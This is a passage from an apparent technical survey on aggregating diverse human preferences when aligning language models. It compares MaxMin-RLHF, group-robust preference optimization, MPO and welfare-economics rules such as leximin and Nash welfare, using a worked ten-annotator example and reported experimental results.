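The models' predicted variances estimate disagreement, and the variance of their predicted means estimates uncertainty about the average rating. Each can have its own coefficient in the penalty. Similarly, Zou and colleagues' design applies the entropic value formula to the scores from each reward model and then across the reward models, with a separate risk parameter each time. If the two parameters are equal, this is equivalent to pooling all the scores and applying a single penalty.

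Separate coefficients for estimation uncertainty and disagreement seem better wherever the data allow them, mainly because a developer has to choose them in different ways. The developer can tune the penalty for estimation uncertainty on fresh human ratings, raising it as long as that improves the average rating and lowering it as the data improve. Tuning the penalty for disagreement this way would always set it to zero, because it is meant to give up some of the average for the sake of people who score a response low.

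## Maximizing the score of the worst-off group

Low quantiles and penalties are applied to each response separately, so they don't measure whether the same people do badly every time. A developer who knows which judgments came from the same people can instead estimate each group's overall score, then train the policy to maximize the lowest one. This approach, called maximin over groups, comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

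### A single reward for distinct groups

The best-known version for language models comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They begin with a negative result about ordinary RLHF. A single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. Take a group that makes up a share η of the annotators. The policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of the policy that would be best for that group by at least

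constant × ε(1 − η)

The constant depends on the reward model's features and the strength of the KL penalty, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups and one pair of responses, ε is the difference between the fractions of the two groups that prefer the first response. The guaranteed shortfall therefore grows as a group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

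Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but they compare a shared policy with one made for a single group. If two groups want opposite things, no shared policy, including a maximin policy, can serve both groups as well as separate policies would. The theorem gives a reason to worry about pooling preferences, but it doesn't show what a developer should do instead.

### Learning the groups and training the policy

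MaxMin-RLHF first groups annotators by their preferences. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model per group, and alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximization. The first step assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices taken together. The second retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. In the first step, small differences between models compound across choices. If one model gives each of an annotator's ten choices a probability of 70% and another gives each 50%, the first gives the whole set a probability about 29 times higher. The method requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no other information about that person.

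The policy then maximizes

(lowest average reward of any group) − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Each round of training estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, identifies the group with the lowest average, and takes one reinforcement-learning step to raise that group's reward. When another group becomes the worst off, training switches to that group's reward model.

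In the ten-annotator table, suppose the two groups are the majority of eight and the minority of two, the starting policy gives the three responses equal probability, and β is 1. The best policy under this objective refuses (C) 82% of the time, sets out several views (B) 15% of the time and answers directly (A) 3% of the time. Both groups then average about 4.6. The policy does not always refuse, because the majority would then get 4 and become the worst-off group.

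### Results for majorities and minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue movie reviews. In their simulated population, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because a single review can satisfy both groups.

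The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each of the three datasets had two groups of simulated users with different preferences. Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering step was set to find two groups and had sorted every user correctly after four rounds.

On the first dataset, a single reward model trained on equal amounts of data from each group correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the other, the model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, so it was wrong about the minority's choices more often than right.

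The next table shows each policy's win rate against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4. In the single-reward rows, group A is the majority wherever the ratio is uneven.

| Training | Dataset 1: A | Dataset 1: B | Dataset 2: A | Dataset 2: B | Dataset 3: A | Dataset 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
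| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Group B does steadily worse on average as its share shrinks, and MaxMin-RLHF avoids this without visibly hurting group A. However, the reward models behind the top row seem to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF's average advantage is 1.4 points for A and 4.3 for B. Each test used 50 prompts, so four points is about two prompts, and a modest loss for the majority could easily go unnoticed.

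### When the minority is small

A maximin objective can only protect a group whose preferences the reward model has learned. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's rewards from that group's comparisons alone, and the estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF served minorities much worse when they were a small part of the data. Their alternative learns a layer of shared features from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's own comparisons only to learn that group's weights on those features.

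The tests of both methods used movie reviews and grade-school math problems. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and a little about length. In math, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate step-by-step ones. The minority's average score for a policy trained on the true rewards was 0.81 on reviews and about 0.42 on math.

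| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared features | Math: MaxMin-RLHF | Math: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features gave the minority higher scores than MaxMin-RLHF did on both tasks when the minority made up 10% of the data or less. On math, MaxMin-RLHF was ahead once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared layer limits what the model can learn from a group's own data. MaxMin-RLHF's math score was lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which extra data shouldn't cause, so differences between training runs are probably larger than the quoted margins of a few thousandths. Mukherjee and colleagues also designed both tasks so that the groups had something in common,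 and without that a minority would gain little from the majority's data.

### Protecting groups through the training loss

A developer can also apply maximin without a reward model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, take the loss that DPO minimizes, compute it separately for each group, and minimize the largest. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which is also the name of an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) Every group has a weight. After each sampled comparison, the algorithm multiplies the weight of the group it came from by

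e^(step size × N/N_g × loss)

where N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group. It rescales the weights to sum to one, then updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. Groups that keep incurring high losses come to dominate training, and the factor N/N_g stops small groups from losing out because the algorithm samples them less often.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method includes the user's group in the prompt, so one policy can answer different groups differently. In the ten-annotator table, it could give A to the eight and C to the two without trading one group's preference off against the other's. The rule therefore mostly guards against learning some groups' preferences badly, and matters less for conflicts over a shared answer.

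The loss also measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, not how well the group fares. A group whose members split evenly on every comparison has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the policy does, whereas a group that splits 90 to 10 can have a loss as low as 0.33. The group with the largest loss may therefore be the one whose members disagree most with each other, and giving that group more weight does nothing to help it.

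The main test trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, Ramesh and colleagues counted a country's most common answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. This removes any disagreement within a country. Over five training runs, a version of the method with a squared loss had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than its ordinary counterpart, because it shifted weight to two countries the model already handled poorly before preference training. The researchers say the method has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. They also warn that the worst-case objective can lower average performance, and offer a compromise between the worst case and the average, which is one of the softer egalitarian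 rules.

### Averages over prompts and single responses

MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's scores over all prompts before taking the minimum across groups, so a group's gains on one topic can offset its losses on another. Suppose users ask two prompts equally often. The first is the one in the ten-annotator table. The second might concern a hobby that only the two dissenters share, and every available response to it gets 2 from the majority and 10 from the dissenters.

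| Response to the first prompt | Majority's average | Dissenters' average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B: several views | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| C: refusal | 3 | 7.5 | 3 |

The rule now picks the direct answer, even though the dissenters still score it 1, because they do well enough on the second prompt to compensate. A rule that takes the minimum separately for each response would still choose the refusal, regardless of the scores on other prompts.

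Letting a group's gains on some prompts offset its losses on others has some merit. People use a chatbot for many things, and if two groups care most about different topics, letting each have its way on its own topics can leave both better off. But good answers on other days don't make up for some harms, such as helping a person in crisis to hurt themselves. A group's average can also combine different people, so the members who lose on one prompt may not be the ones who gain on another.

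Evaluations often allow the same offsetting. For instance, *APPA* (2026), which proposes a method for training on the preferences of several groups, averages each group's scores over all test questions and reports the lowest average as the minimum score. A system could do well on this measure and still fail one group completely on a few subjects.

The response-by-response rule is harder to apply. Comparisons between responses determine a group's rewards on each prompt only up to an added constant. If the developer averages over prompts, each group's constants combine into one unknown number, but to take the minimum for each response, the developer needs the right constant for every group on every prompt.

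### Comparing how well groups fare

Even a minimum over averages needs a common zero and a common scale, because it treats one group's 3 as worse than another group's 4. Adding a constant to every score from one group changes none of that group's comparisons, but it can change which option maximin selects. If the two dissenters' scores all rise by 4, the lowest group scores for A, B and C become 5, 7 and 4, and maximin switches from the refusal to B. If the dissenters' scores rise by 10 instead, maximin switches to A. MaxMin-RLHF as published compares the groups' average rewards without adjusting them, so which group counts as worst off may depend partly on where each reward model's zero happens to fall.

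The Bradley-Terry formula sets the scale of a group's rewards by how noisy the group's choices are. Rewards are therefore spaced more widely for a group that chooses consistently than for one that chooses carelessly, even though consistency is a poor guide to how much a group has at stake.

One natural convention is to set every group's average reward under the starting policy to zero, so that the rule compares improvements. If one group doesn't care which response it gets, its reward is zero under every policy, so the lowest group reward can never exceed zero. Any move away from the starting policy then incurs a KL penalty without raising the lowest reward. The starting policy is therefore optimal, even if another policy would be better for every other group.

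The choice of zero also affects a lemma by Mukherjee and colleagues, which identifies the worst-off group as the one whose own optimal policy spreads its probability most evenly. This will often be the group with the weakest preferences. Adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off but doesn't change that group's optimal policy, so the lemma can hold only for particular choices of zero.

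A developer can instead measure each group's score against a reference point, such as the group's score for the refusal or for the response it rates highest. If the reference point is the highest-rated response, the amount by which another response falls short of it is the group's regret. Minimax regret chooses the response whose largest regret across the groups is smallest.

| Rule | A: direct answer | B: several views | C: refusal | Choice | What it requires |
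|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group score | 1 | 3 | 4 | C | Common zero and scale |
| Lowest gain over the refusal | −4 | −2 | 0 | C | Common scale |
| Largest regret | 4 | 2 | 5 | B | Common scale |
| Lowest score after stretching each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B | The same stakes for every group |

Measuring gains relative to the refusal removes the need for a common zero but favors refusing. The refusal's lowest gain is always zero, so no other response can beat it if some group would rather have the refusal. Regret treats the refusal like any other response. If refusing leaves the majority 5 points below its best option, that counts as much as leaving the dissenters 5 points below theirs.

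Minimax regret still compares sizes of loss between groups. If a point for a dissenter counted less than half as much as a point for a majority member, the rule would pick A, and if it counted more than 2.5 times as much, the rule would pick C. Another weakness is that adding a response can change which of the others the rule picks. Suppose the system also considers a response that the dissenters score 10 and the majority scores 1. The dissenters' best available score rises from 5 to 10, and the largest regrets become 9 for A, 7 for B, 5 for C and 8 for the new response. The rule then switches from B to C, the refusal, whereas raw maximin makes the same choice with or without the extra response. A developer who uses minimax regret therefore has to decide which responses count as available.

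### Mixing separately trained policies

A method called MPO arrives at a form of minimax regret from another direction. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one group's rewards are below all the others' for every response, maximin follows that group alone. They correct each group's reward r on a prompt to

r − (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × r) under the starting policy)

They present this as a way to put rewards on a shared scale. The term they subtract is also the best KL-penalized reward the group could get on that prompt from a policy of its own. Maximizing the lowest corrected reward, less the KL penalty, is therefore the same as minimizing the largest regret. The subtraction gives the groups' rewards a common zero point, but it can't correct for a group whose rewards are on a larger scale.

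The correction also makes the problem much cheaper to solve. The developer trains one policy per group, or takes existing ones, and the best compromise gives each response a probability proportional to

π₁^λ₁ × π₂^λ₂ × …

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the groups' own policies and the weights λ sum to one. Only the weights remain to be found, which takes no further reinforcement learning. In the ten-annotator table, with β again at 1, the majority's weight is 0.47. The mixture chooses A 34% of the time, B 39% and C 27%, whereas the uncorrected objective refused 82% of the time.

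Wang, Gui and colleagues compared the method with MaxMin-RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using three criteria instead of groups of people. They also included Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the separately trained models. The figures are win rates against the starting model, excluding ties, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

| Method | KL penalty | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
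|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | Weak | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Weak | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% |
| MPO | Weak | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| Reward Soups | Strong | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Strong | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| MPO | Strong | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

MPO has the highest minimum under both settings. But with the weak penalty, all three methods made the model less helpful than it was before training, and a policy trained only for humor had a minimum of 44.4%, almost the same as MaxMin-RLHF's. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how objectives are combined, because MaxMin-RLHF used reward models taken from the internet, while MPO's policies learned directly from the preference data. In practice, MPO needs several models in memory at once, and its weights have to be found again whenever an objective is added.

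### Guarantees for every group at once

Maximin provides a guarantee only for the worst-off group. If one group is hard to please, the others may get much lower scores than they could have had without lowering anyone else's. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, aim for a guarantee that covers every group. They consider chatbots with user accounts, which can give different users different answers. A group's distortion is the score it would get from its own best fixed lottery, the single set of probabilities over responses that is best for that group, divided by the score it gets from the chatbot.

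If the groups are separate, one can simply train a policy for each. Real groups overlap, since the same person may be young, religious and a nurse, and ten groups can combine in up to 1,024 ways. Brodkey and colleagues keep one lottery per group, combine the lotteries of whichever groups a user belongs to, and update them from a single comparison by that user. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most

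(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

where utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is how sharply choices follow them. The bound is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. It does better for a group whose members share a favorite response, where distortion approaches 1. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest, so small minorities remain expensive to protect.

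In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignores groups. This means it got about 93% of what its own best lottery would have given it, up from 78%. The comparisons were simulated from the ratings, and choosing a coffee is simpler than answering a contested question. Rescaling a group's utilities doesn't change the ratio, but moving their zero point does, so comparing groups still requires an assumption about where zero is. Much of the gain also depends on giving different people different answers, so the result doesn't settle what to say in a public document or a shared conversation.

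### The same problem in inverse reward design

Researchers met the problem of the missing zero earlier, in work on robots. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function an engineer writes as evidence about what the engineer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava, which the written reward doesn't mention. The robot infers a range of reward functions that would all have produced good behavior in the test environment. Some of them penalize lava heavily, so a robot that plans cautiously avoids it.

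Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the probabilities inferred for candidate reward functions stay the same if every feature of the training environment shifts by a constant. Such a shift changes the rewards under each candidate by a different amount, so the candidates have no common zero point. A planner that maximizes the worst case over the candidates could therefore follow whichever one gives low rewards everywhere, much as maximin can follow a single group.

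According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a planner can measure each state's reward relative to that of some baseline features. It can also take the worst case either state by state or over a whole trajectory. This is the same choice as the earlier one between single responses and whole policies, because a trajectory's total lets a good stretch offset a bad one. The candidate reward functions in this work are guesses about one engineer's intentions, so asking the engineer could settle which is right, whereas asking the ten annotators again would not resolve their disagreement.

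### Choosing the groups

The results of all these rules depend on how people are grouped, and maximin protects dissenters only if the groups roughly match the disagreement. In the ten-annotator table, suppose the developer divides people into two age groups, each with four of the majority and one dissenter. Both groups then average 7.4 for A, 6.2 for B and 4.2 for C, so maximin picks A, as the mean does. Even if both dissenters are in the same group of five, that group averages 5.8 for A, 5.4 for B and 4.4 for C, and maximin still picks A.

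People can understand declared groups, such as the countries in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, and argue about them in public. Declared groups also suit cases where a developer owes fair treatment to a particular group, whether or not its members agree with each other. But using them requires personal data and hides disagreement within a country or religion. Brodkey and colleagues' overlapping groups reduce the need to choose a single division, though someone still has to decide which groups to include.

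Learned clusters are designed to follow the disagreement between people, but their weak point is that the developer has to set the number of clusters in advance. MaxMin-RLHF got the right number in an experiment with two clean groups of equal size. With three camps and two clusters, the smallest camp would probably end up in a cluster with a larger one, and its members' judgments would again be averaged with that camp's. Assigning each person to a single cluster works poorly for someone who sides with one camp on religion and another on drugs. Clusters can also form around preferences that nobody would want to protect, such as a taste for long answers.

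Treating each annotator as a separate group avoids having to draw group boundaries, but it requires the most data. Few annotators make enough comparisons to train an individual reward model, and the lowest of hundreds of poor estimates will often be the one with the largest error. Even with perfect estimates, one person's low score could effectively veto an option for everyone, which gives people a reason to report false scores.

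## Egalitarian rules between the average and the worst-off

Welfare economists have developed several families of rules that lie between the average, which doesn't depend on who gets the low scores, and maximin, which depends only on the score of the worst-off. These families differ in how much extra weight they give low scores and in what the scores must mean for the result to make sense.

### Means, products and ranks

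For positive scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalized mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives low scores more influence, and as p falls toward minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Values above 1 would reward inequality, which is why *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) limits the family to p of at most 1. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean:

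M(0) = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

Ranking responses this way gives the same order as multiplying the scores together, a rule that economists call Nash welfare. Under this rule, proportional changes matter, so raising one person's score from 1 to 2 offsets lowering another's from 8 to 4.

Leximin first compares responses by their lowest scores, as maximin does. If two responses tie, it compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on. Suppose ten annotators score two responses, and the first gets one 4 and nine 9s while the second gets ten 4s. Maximin ranks them equally, but leximin ranks the first higher.

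Rank-weighted averages sort the scores and give each position a weight:

w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second-lowest + … + wₙ × highest

The weights sum to one and never increase along the line. As *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, putting all the weight on the first position gives maximin, and making each weight vastly larger than the next gives leximin. CVaR also belongs to this family, because it weights the bottom share equally and gives the rest no weight. *LEMUR* (2026) measures its results with weights that halve at each position. Gini weights fall in equal steps, so for ten people they are 19%, 17% and so on down to 1%. The resulting score is the mean minus the mean times the Gini coefficient, a form that *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) groups with other penalties for inequality.

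| Rule | A: direct answer | B: several views | C: refusal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 7.40 | 6.20 | 4.20 | A |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 5.80 | 5.91 | 4.18 | B |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 3.46 | 5.53 | 4.17 | B |
| Leximin (lowest score shown) | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Gini weights | 6.12 | 5.56 | 4.04 | A |
| Halving weights | 2.994 | 3.997 | 4.003 | C |

The generalized mean picks A when p is above about 0.06, B when p is between about −4.9 and 0.06, and C when p is lower. Nash welfare is the case p = 0, so it picks the compromise, B, only narrowly. Rank-weighted averages pick B when the two lowest positions together get between half and about three quarters of the weight. Gini weights give them 36%, and halving weights give them just over 75%.

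### Which rules need a meaningful zero

The next table shows which changes to the scores can alter each rule's choice.

| Rule | Adding a constant to everyone's scores | Adding a constant to one person's scores | Multiplying everyone's scores | Multiplying one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Other generalized means | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
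| Leximin and rank weights | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entropic value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Generalized means other than the average need a true zero, a score equivalent to getting nothing. Leximin, rank weights and the entropic value don't need a true zero, but like maximin they need everyone's scores to share a zero and a scale. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* that the average is the only generalized mean that doesn't depend on each person's zero, and Nash welfare is the only one that doesn't depend on each person's scale. This makes Nash welfare attractive when some annotators use a wider range of scores than others.

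A rating form has no true zero, and Nash welfare depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every score in the ten-annotator table gives geometric means of 7.25 for A, 6.96 for B and 5.19 for C, so Nash welfare switches to A. Subtracting 1, so that the scale runs from 0 to 9, turns A's two scores of 1 into zeros and gives A a Nash welfare of zero, however high the other eight scores are. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) also notes that one person at zero brings both Nash welfare and the minimum to zero.

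The usual remedy, from bargaining theory, is to multiply each person's gain over a fallback. If the fallback is the refusal, A and B both leave the dissenters worse off than that, and only C remains. If the fallback is each person's own lowest score, only B has a product above zero. So Nash welfare can pick any of the three responses, depending on where the developer sets the zero point.

### The entropic value as a measure of inequality

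Economists often express inequality through the equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For the Kolm-Pollak family of welfare measures, this level is the entropic value, with θ replaced by κ, a parameter for aversion to inequality. At κ = 1, response A has a value of 2.61, so a response that all ten annotators scored 2.61 would count as equally good. The gap of 4.8 between this value and A's mean, which is interpreted as a risk premium in DARC, is here the loss due to inequality.

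Urban planners use the formula to compare distances to services, as in *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024). For language models, *APPA* describes a rule by Park and colleagues that uses the same formula, with the opposite sign for the parameter, to combine people's rewards.

Generalized means are the equivalents of another family, usually named after Atkinson. According to *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024), multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies the Atkinson equivalent by that constant, while adding a constant to every score adds it to the Kolm-Pollak equivalent. The difference matters when a model predicts harm. *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2014) shows that the standard Atkinson index is unsuitable for bad outcomes such as pollution, and recommends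 Kolm-Pollak for good and bad outcomes alike. If harm is 10 minus the score, Response A does 1 unit of harm to eight people and 9 units to two, an average of 2.6. The geometric mean is only 1.55, so it makes harm look smaller when a few people bear most of it. With the Kolm-Pollak formula, the developer can measure harm instead, reverse the sign of κ and get the same ranking of responses.

### Risk and inequality

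Aversion to risk and aversion to inequality are different attitudes, even though the same formula can represent both. Before anyone knows who will use the chatbot, response A is a gamble with an 80% chance of a 9 and a 20% chance of a 1. Once the users are known, A gives the same two people a 1 every time.

Consider two people and a coin toss. The table compares three ways of applying the geometric mean.

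| Case | Heads | Tails | Each person's average first | Each toss first, then average | All four scores pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed winner | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The coin picks the winner | 9 and 1 | 1 and 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared fate | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The fixed-winner case involves inequality without risk, and the shared-fate case involves risk without inequality. Pooling treats all three cases alike, and a distributional reward model does this when it records only how often each score occurs.

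The first two calculations differ in whether they treat a fair chance as making up for an unequal result. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fairness requires taking each party's average first. Like averaging a group's scores over prompts, this lets good outcomes make up for serious harms. Neither calculation ranks the shared fate below a certain 5 for both people, though a cautious person would. A developer who cares about both risk and inequality needs two parameters, one for the risk each person faces and one for the differences between people. Much of the literature uses only one. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), for instance, notes that its regret-aversion coefficient can equally be read as measuring aversion to unequal regret.

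### Rawls and Harsanyi

John Rawls gave the best-known argument for prioritizing the worst-off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would judge institutions by how the worst-off group fares. He thought these people would have reason to be cautious because they have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and could face outcomes nobody could accept under other principles. He also objected that utilitarians treat society like one person who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, although the people who lose and the people who gain are different.

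Only part of this applies to a chatbot. A developer usually has some idea how many users will object. People could accept a clumsy answer about taxes, but perhaps not advice that pushes someone toward suicide. Rawls was also writing about institutions that distribute rights, income and opportunities. In 1974 he said he did not intend maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

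In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society should choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. He supported this with a 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarizes. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that society's preferences also obey them and treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

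In a 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi gave two counterexamples to maximin. In the first, a person with a dull job in New York gets a much better offer in Chicago but would have to fly there. Because there is a tiny chance the plane will crash, the person should stay under maximin. In the second, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under maximin, the doctor should treat the dying patient, who would gain a few months at most. Harsanyi did not accept the defense that maximin applies only to large-scale questions, since he saw no reason for a basic moral principle to change with the number of people involved.

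The theorem gives less support to averaging annotators' scores than it seems to. Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices under risk, so they include each person's own caution, which ratings on a form may not. If someone would rather have a certain 4 than a coin toss between 9 and 1, their utility does not rise linearly with the score. If everyone's utility were the logarithm of their score, the sum of utilities would rank responses as Nash welfare does, and Harsanyi's argument would favor B. The choice between averaging and the softer egalitarian rules therefore depends partly on what the scores measure, which a developer could investigate by asking annotators to choose between gambles.

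### Priority and leveling down

In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), Derek Parfit distinguished two views that often recommend the same thing. On the first, it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. On the second, which he called the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how other people fare. He compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who would struggle to breathe even if nobody lived lower down.

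His leveling-down objection applies to the first view. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be better in one way, because it would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind. An egalitarian can reply that it would be much worse overall, but many people can't see any way in which it would be better, since it helps nobody.

Generalized means and the entropic value fit the priority view, because each person's contribution to the ranking depends only on that person's score. Rank weights depend on how people's scores compare, so they are closer to the first view. None of these rules ranks a response above one that everyone scores higher, but a variance penalty can, as can any measure based only on how equal the scores are.

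Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that the priority view fails to distinguish risk from inequality. The view gives extra weight to a low outcome even when the risk and the possible gain both fall on one person and nobody else is affected. They thought it reasonable to follow that person's own attitude to risk, and to be more protective only when one person's gain comes at another's expense. If they are right, a chatbot should be more cautious about an answer that would be good for some users and bad for others than about an equally uncertain answer whose good and bad effects would fall on the same person.

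### Many small gains against one large loss

Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden (2010), in *The Tyranny of Non-Aggregation versus the Tyranny of Aggregation in Social Choices*, found that rules meeting some standard conditions have trouble avoiding both of two faults. One is imposing a huge loss on a badly-off person to give tiny gains to enough others. The other is denying large gains to any number of people to spare the worst-off a tiny loss.

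Suppose one person's score would fall from 5 to 1, and everyone else's would rise from 9 to 9.1. The table shows how many others must gain before each rule accepts the change.

| Rule | Others who must gain |
|---|---|
| Mean | 41 |
| Geometric mean | 146 |
| Harmonic mean | 656 |
| Entropic value, θ = 1 | About 30,800 |
| Leximin | No number is enough |

A more protective parameter raises the number of people whose small gains would outweigh serious harm to one person, but the number stays finite. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even the entropic rule would let trivial conveniences outweigh that harm. Leximin has the opposite fault, since it would forbid lowering one person from 1 to 0.99 even if that raised a million others from 2 to 10.

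Halving weights seem to avoid this problem, because the worst-off person always has about half the total weight. A rule that uses them rejects the first trade for any number of people and accepts the second. But the result depends on how many people the developer asks. With five annotators in the same proportions, four in the majority and one dissenter, halving weights give A 4.87, B 4.94 and C 4.03, so the choice is B. With ten annotators the choice is C, and with a hundred the twenty dissenters have almost all the weight.

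Surveys may not settle how much aversion to inequality is right either. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) fitted welfare functions to people's judgments and found two peaks in the distribution of estimated inequality aversion, so a single average would describe few people well.

### How often the rules choose differently

The most complete test with people found no reliable difference between the rules. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited small groups in the UK to write opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Their fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, wrote 16 candidate consensus statements for each group. A reward model used each member's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with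 each candidate, and a welfare function combined these predictions to choose one statement. The members then rated that statement on a seven-point scale.

The system worked well when it used the average as its rule. People preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, 40.8% of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. When the model had not seen a member's opinion, that member's agreement was about half a point lower, so the statements responded to the particular group.

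Bakker and colleagues then compared statements chosen by the average, Nash welfare and the minimum. No rule's statements scored best by that rule's own standard, as they should have if the choice of rule mattered. The only difference distinguishable from chance was that statements chosen by the average had higher minimum ratings than those chosen by the minimum, the opposite of what would be expected. The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already raised the lowest ratings, so the other rules could add little.

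The null result may also be due to the lack of a common zero point for the members' scores. The reward model learned from comparisons, so the level of each member's scores was arbitrary, and the minimum may have followed whichever member's level happened to be lowest. Nash welfare has the same weakness, but the average does not. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the rules would agree if the scores were comparable.

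These rules agree in many ordinary cases. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on scenarios built from six two-player games, found that the average, the minimum and Nash welfare picked the same best outcome in 90% of scenarios. All the exceptions came from Chicken, a game in which the average is often the same whether both players cooperate or only one gives way.

Zhong and colleagues designed their simulation so that the parties' preferences conflict. It has 24 parties in three equal clusters, three prompts and nine possible actions, three of which each please one cluster. It does not use a language model. Readers can calculate the best policy under each rule from the rewards they list.

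| Rule | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 | 0.78 |
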